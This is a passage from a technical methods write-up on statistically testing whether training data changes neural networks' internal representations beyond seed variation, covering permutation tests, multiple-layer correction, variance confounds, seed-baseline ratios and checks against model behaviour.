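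They used it to compare two ways of training on the text with swapped pronouns, either by continuing from an existing run or by starting from scratch. With 25 runs of each kind, the gender correlations averaged 0.256 and 0.192. The p-value depended heavily on what they resampled:

| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

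The difference looked clear when compared only with the variation between seeds. But the test covered only 60 occupations, and a different selection could plausibly have removed the difference. Adding more runs would not have solved this problem.

The method needs some changes before we can apply it to internal distances. Sellam and colleagues' proof covers scores computed for one model and averaged over examples, such as accuracy, but a distance is computed for a pair of models. If the bootstrap draws the same run twice, the distance between the copies is zero, so we have to leave such pairs out. Resampling passages also raises the SVCCA similarity expected by chance, because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original passages and so has fewer distinct rows. Instead of resampling passages, it is safer to divide the probe set into several parts by whole passages and calculate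 T separately on each, provided that every part still has many more rows than directions kept.

### Testing many layers at once

A 12-layer model gives 12 values of T, and one of them may be large by chance. The usual Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With five runs per condition, the smallest possible corrected p-value is 12/126, or about 0.095, so no layer can pass at 0.05.

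A better method is to take the largest T across all layers and compare it with the largest T under every other division of the runs, using the same division for all layers. This corrects for the search across layers, as Gröger and colleagues do with shuffled rows, and accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers. If the real division gives the largest maximum of all 126, the p-value is 1/126 even though we searched every layer. Distances are often larger and more variable in some layers than in others, so we should first divide each layer's T by its standard deviation across the divisions. If a study tests both SVCCA and attention divergence, the maximum should include both.

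### When only the variability differs

The permutation test assumes that if the data had no effect, the two groups of runs would have the same distribution. A low p-value could therefore mean that fiction makes the runs more variable without changing the average model. How likely this is depends on the distance and on the number of runs in each group.

With squared Euclidean distances, T depends only on the difference between the means. *Energy distance and kernel mean embeddings for two-sample survival testing* (2019) notes that for energy distances in general, a value of zero with squared distances implies equal means but not equal distributions. With unsquared Euclidean distances, the energy distance is positive whenever the distributions differ, as Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) note in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*.

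Suppose, as an extreme case, that a small study has three identical news runs and three fiction runs, each one unit from the news runs in directions at right angles to one another. The fiction runs are then √2, or 1.41, apart. With ordinary distances, T = 1 − (0 + 1.41)/2 = 0.29, while every other division gives −0.03. The test therefore returns its smallest p-value, even if further fiction runs would scatter evenly around the news runs. With squared distances, T = 1 − (0 + 2)/2 = 0, and every other division also gives zero.

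Unequal group sizes can cause false alarms even with squared distances. Suppose there are ten news runs and three fiction runs, and the fiction runs have four times the variance. The variance of the difference between the group averages is then 1/10 + 4/3 = 1.43 times the news variance. Shuffling moves many of the fiction runs into the larger group, which reduces this figure to 4/10 + 1/3 = 0.73, so the test underestimates how large T can be by chance. The two figures are equal when the groups are the same size, which is a good reason to avoid comparing a large existing collection with only a few new runs.

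The squared version of SVCCA also has a small bias that more runs don't remove. The tables P all have the same length, so the average of very different tables is shorter than the average of similar ones. Two conditions with different variability therefore can't have the same mean. If the average distance is 0.20 between news runs and 0.60 between fiction runs, T is at least (√0.4 − √0.2)² = 0.034, even if both groups centre on the same directions. With averages of 0.10 and 0.20, the minimum is only 0.0015, so the bias matters only when the variability differs greatly. Reporting both within-condition averages alongside T lets readers check whether it does.

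### A new seed, a new sample or a new source

Suppose all the news runs train on one collection of articles and all the fiction runs on one collection of novels. A significant T then shows that these two collections had different effects, but not that news and fiction generally do, because two collections of news articles might also lead to different models.

There are three kinds of comparison to distinguish here. These invented averages assume that news and fiction runs are equally variable:

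| What differs between two runs | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Only the seed | 0.15 |
| The seed and the sample of texts from one source | 0.18 |
| The seed and the source | 0.26 |

Runs on the two different collections are 0.11 further apart than runs on the same texts. But 0.03 of that would probably also appear between two samples of news, so only 0.08 is evidence of a difference between news and fiction. To estimate this difference directly, we can give every run its own sample of articles or novels. The variation between samples then affects the distances within each condition, and T subtracts it along with the effect of the seed. The drawback is that, with five runs per corpus, each run trains on only a fifth of the text.

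Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, made similar comparisons with image networks, but never changed the seed and the training images together. They calculated the distances between each network's activations for 1,000 test images, then measured how well these distances agreed between networks. In ten networks that differed only in their initial weights, the shared variance fell to 44% in the last layer. They also split the training images in two ways, into halves with the same ten categories and into halves with five categories each, and trained five networks on each half. Changing the initial weights reduced the agreement about as much as training on entirely different images of the same categories.

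This is good evidence that changing the seed can have as large an effect as drawing a new sample. But the networks that Mehrer and colleagues trained on different halves of the images started from the same weights, which may have made them more alike. Each also trained on half as many images as the original ten networks did. The study therefore can't show how much new images would add to the effect of a new seed.

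### Why dividing by the seed baseline can mislead

A ratio of distances, such as "news and fiction models are twice as far apart as two news models", can change just because the seed baseline changes. Suppose two runs on the same data have a distance of 0.01 in an early layer and 0.20 in a late one, while runs on different data have distances of 0.03 and 0.35. The ratio is 3 in the early layer and 1.75 in the late one, which suggests that the data mainly affected the early layer. But T is larger in the late layer, at 0.15 compared with 0.02 in the early one.

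The seed baseline also depends on the training settings. When Mehrer and colleagues trained with dropout, randomly switching off 60% of the neurons at each step, agreement between their networks rose from 44% to 65%. A study that used dropout could therefore report a larger ratio for the same effect of the data.

Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, provide a real example of the problem. They compared people rather than training runs, using electrical recordings of the brain from 19 volunteers who imagined moving their hands, feet or tongue. They trained networks on the recordings with an added penalty meant to make the representations of different people more alike. They then measured how well people agreed on which movements were similar, and estimated a ceiling from how well each person matched the average of the others:

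| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.153 | 0.135 |
| Ceiling | 0.326 | 0.252 |
| Ceiling minus agreement | 0.173 | 0.116 |
| Agreement divided by ceiling | 0.47 | 0.54 |

Agreement fell with the penalty, but the ceiling fell further, so the penalty looks effective by both the difference and the ratio. These averages come from only three seeds, and the seed explained 57–69% of the variance in the measures. The fall in agreement is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign that agreement improved.

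Notaro and colleagues point out that their agreement and ceiling respond differently to noise, so the difference between them has no simple meaning. T is also a difference, but it is easier to interpret because, for squared Euclidean distances, the same variances appear in both of its terms. Even so, a study should report all three averages, because T could fall if the conditions became more alike or if the measure became less sensitive.

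### Does the internal difference affect behaviour?

An internal difference that passes all these tests may still have no effect on what the models do. An easy first check is to apply the same test to their outputs. If the models share a tokenizer, we can compute T from the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their next-token predictions. Each token has the same ID in every model, so no matching is needed and the derivation holds exactly. The probe set should include both news and fiction, since the models may agree on one and differ on the other.

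If this test finds nothing, the outputs may still differ, because the study may have had too few runs or inputs to detect a difference. Mutlu used a stricter test for a related question, whether two networks with different training orders contained equally accessible information about handwritten digits. Before looking for a difference, one sets a margin too small to matter, in this case half a percentage point of accuracy. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.22 points, entirely within the margin, which is positive evidence that the networks were equivalent for that purpose.

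If the outputs do differ, we can test whether the internal difference is related to the difference in behaviour. Ding and colleagues correlated internal distances with gaps in accuracy, and we can similarly check whether news runs that are internally closer to the fiction runs also predict fiction better. We have to calculate this correlation separately within each condition. If we pooled the news and fiction runs, any two measures that differed between the conditions would be correlated, even if they had nothing to do with each other. With only five runs per condition, however, the correlation would have to be very strong to stand out from chance.

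We can get better evidence by replacing a news model's activations at one layer with a fiction model's, after fitting a linear map between them on separate text, and measuring how much the predictions change. Any replacement will disrupt the model somewhat, so we need to repeat this with activations from a second news model. If the fiction model's activations improve predictions on fiction and the second news model's don't, the layer contains a difference that affects behaviour. If both replacements change the predictions in the same way, we have no evidence from this test that the internal difference matters for that text.
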